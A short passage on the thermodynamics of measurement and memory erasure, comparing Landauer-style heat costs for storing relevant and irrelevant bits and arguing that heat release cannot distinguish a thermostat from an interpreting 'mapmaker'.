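Here I is the information gained about the question, in bits, and H is the entropy of the record in the working memory. If an instrument gives a random 10-bit reading and only 1 bit is relevant to the question, the minimum is 11kT ln 2 when the agent stores the whole reading and 2kT ln 2 when it keeps only the relevant bit. Bennett would object to including I, since he argued that measurement can be done without using energy. Either way, an irrelevant random bit in the memory takes as much energy to clear as a relevant one, so relevance saves energy only when it leads the agent to store less.

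Lerchner's mapmaker uses energy to sort a continuous world into symbols, but so does a thermostat when it turns a range of temperatures into "on" or "off". If both merge the same number of equally likely states, the minimum heat they must release is the same. We can't tell from the heat which of them, if either, is interpreting anything. The reader's effort also doesn't create the match between the letter and its duplicate, because a circuit could have used that match to reset the memory without using energy before she read the letter.
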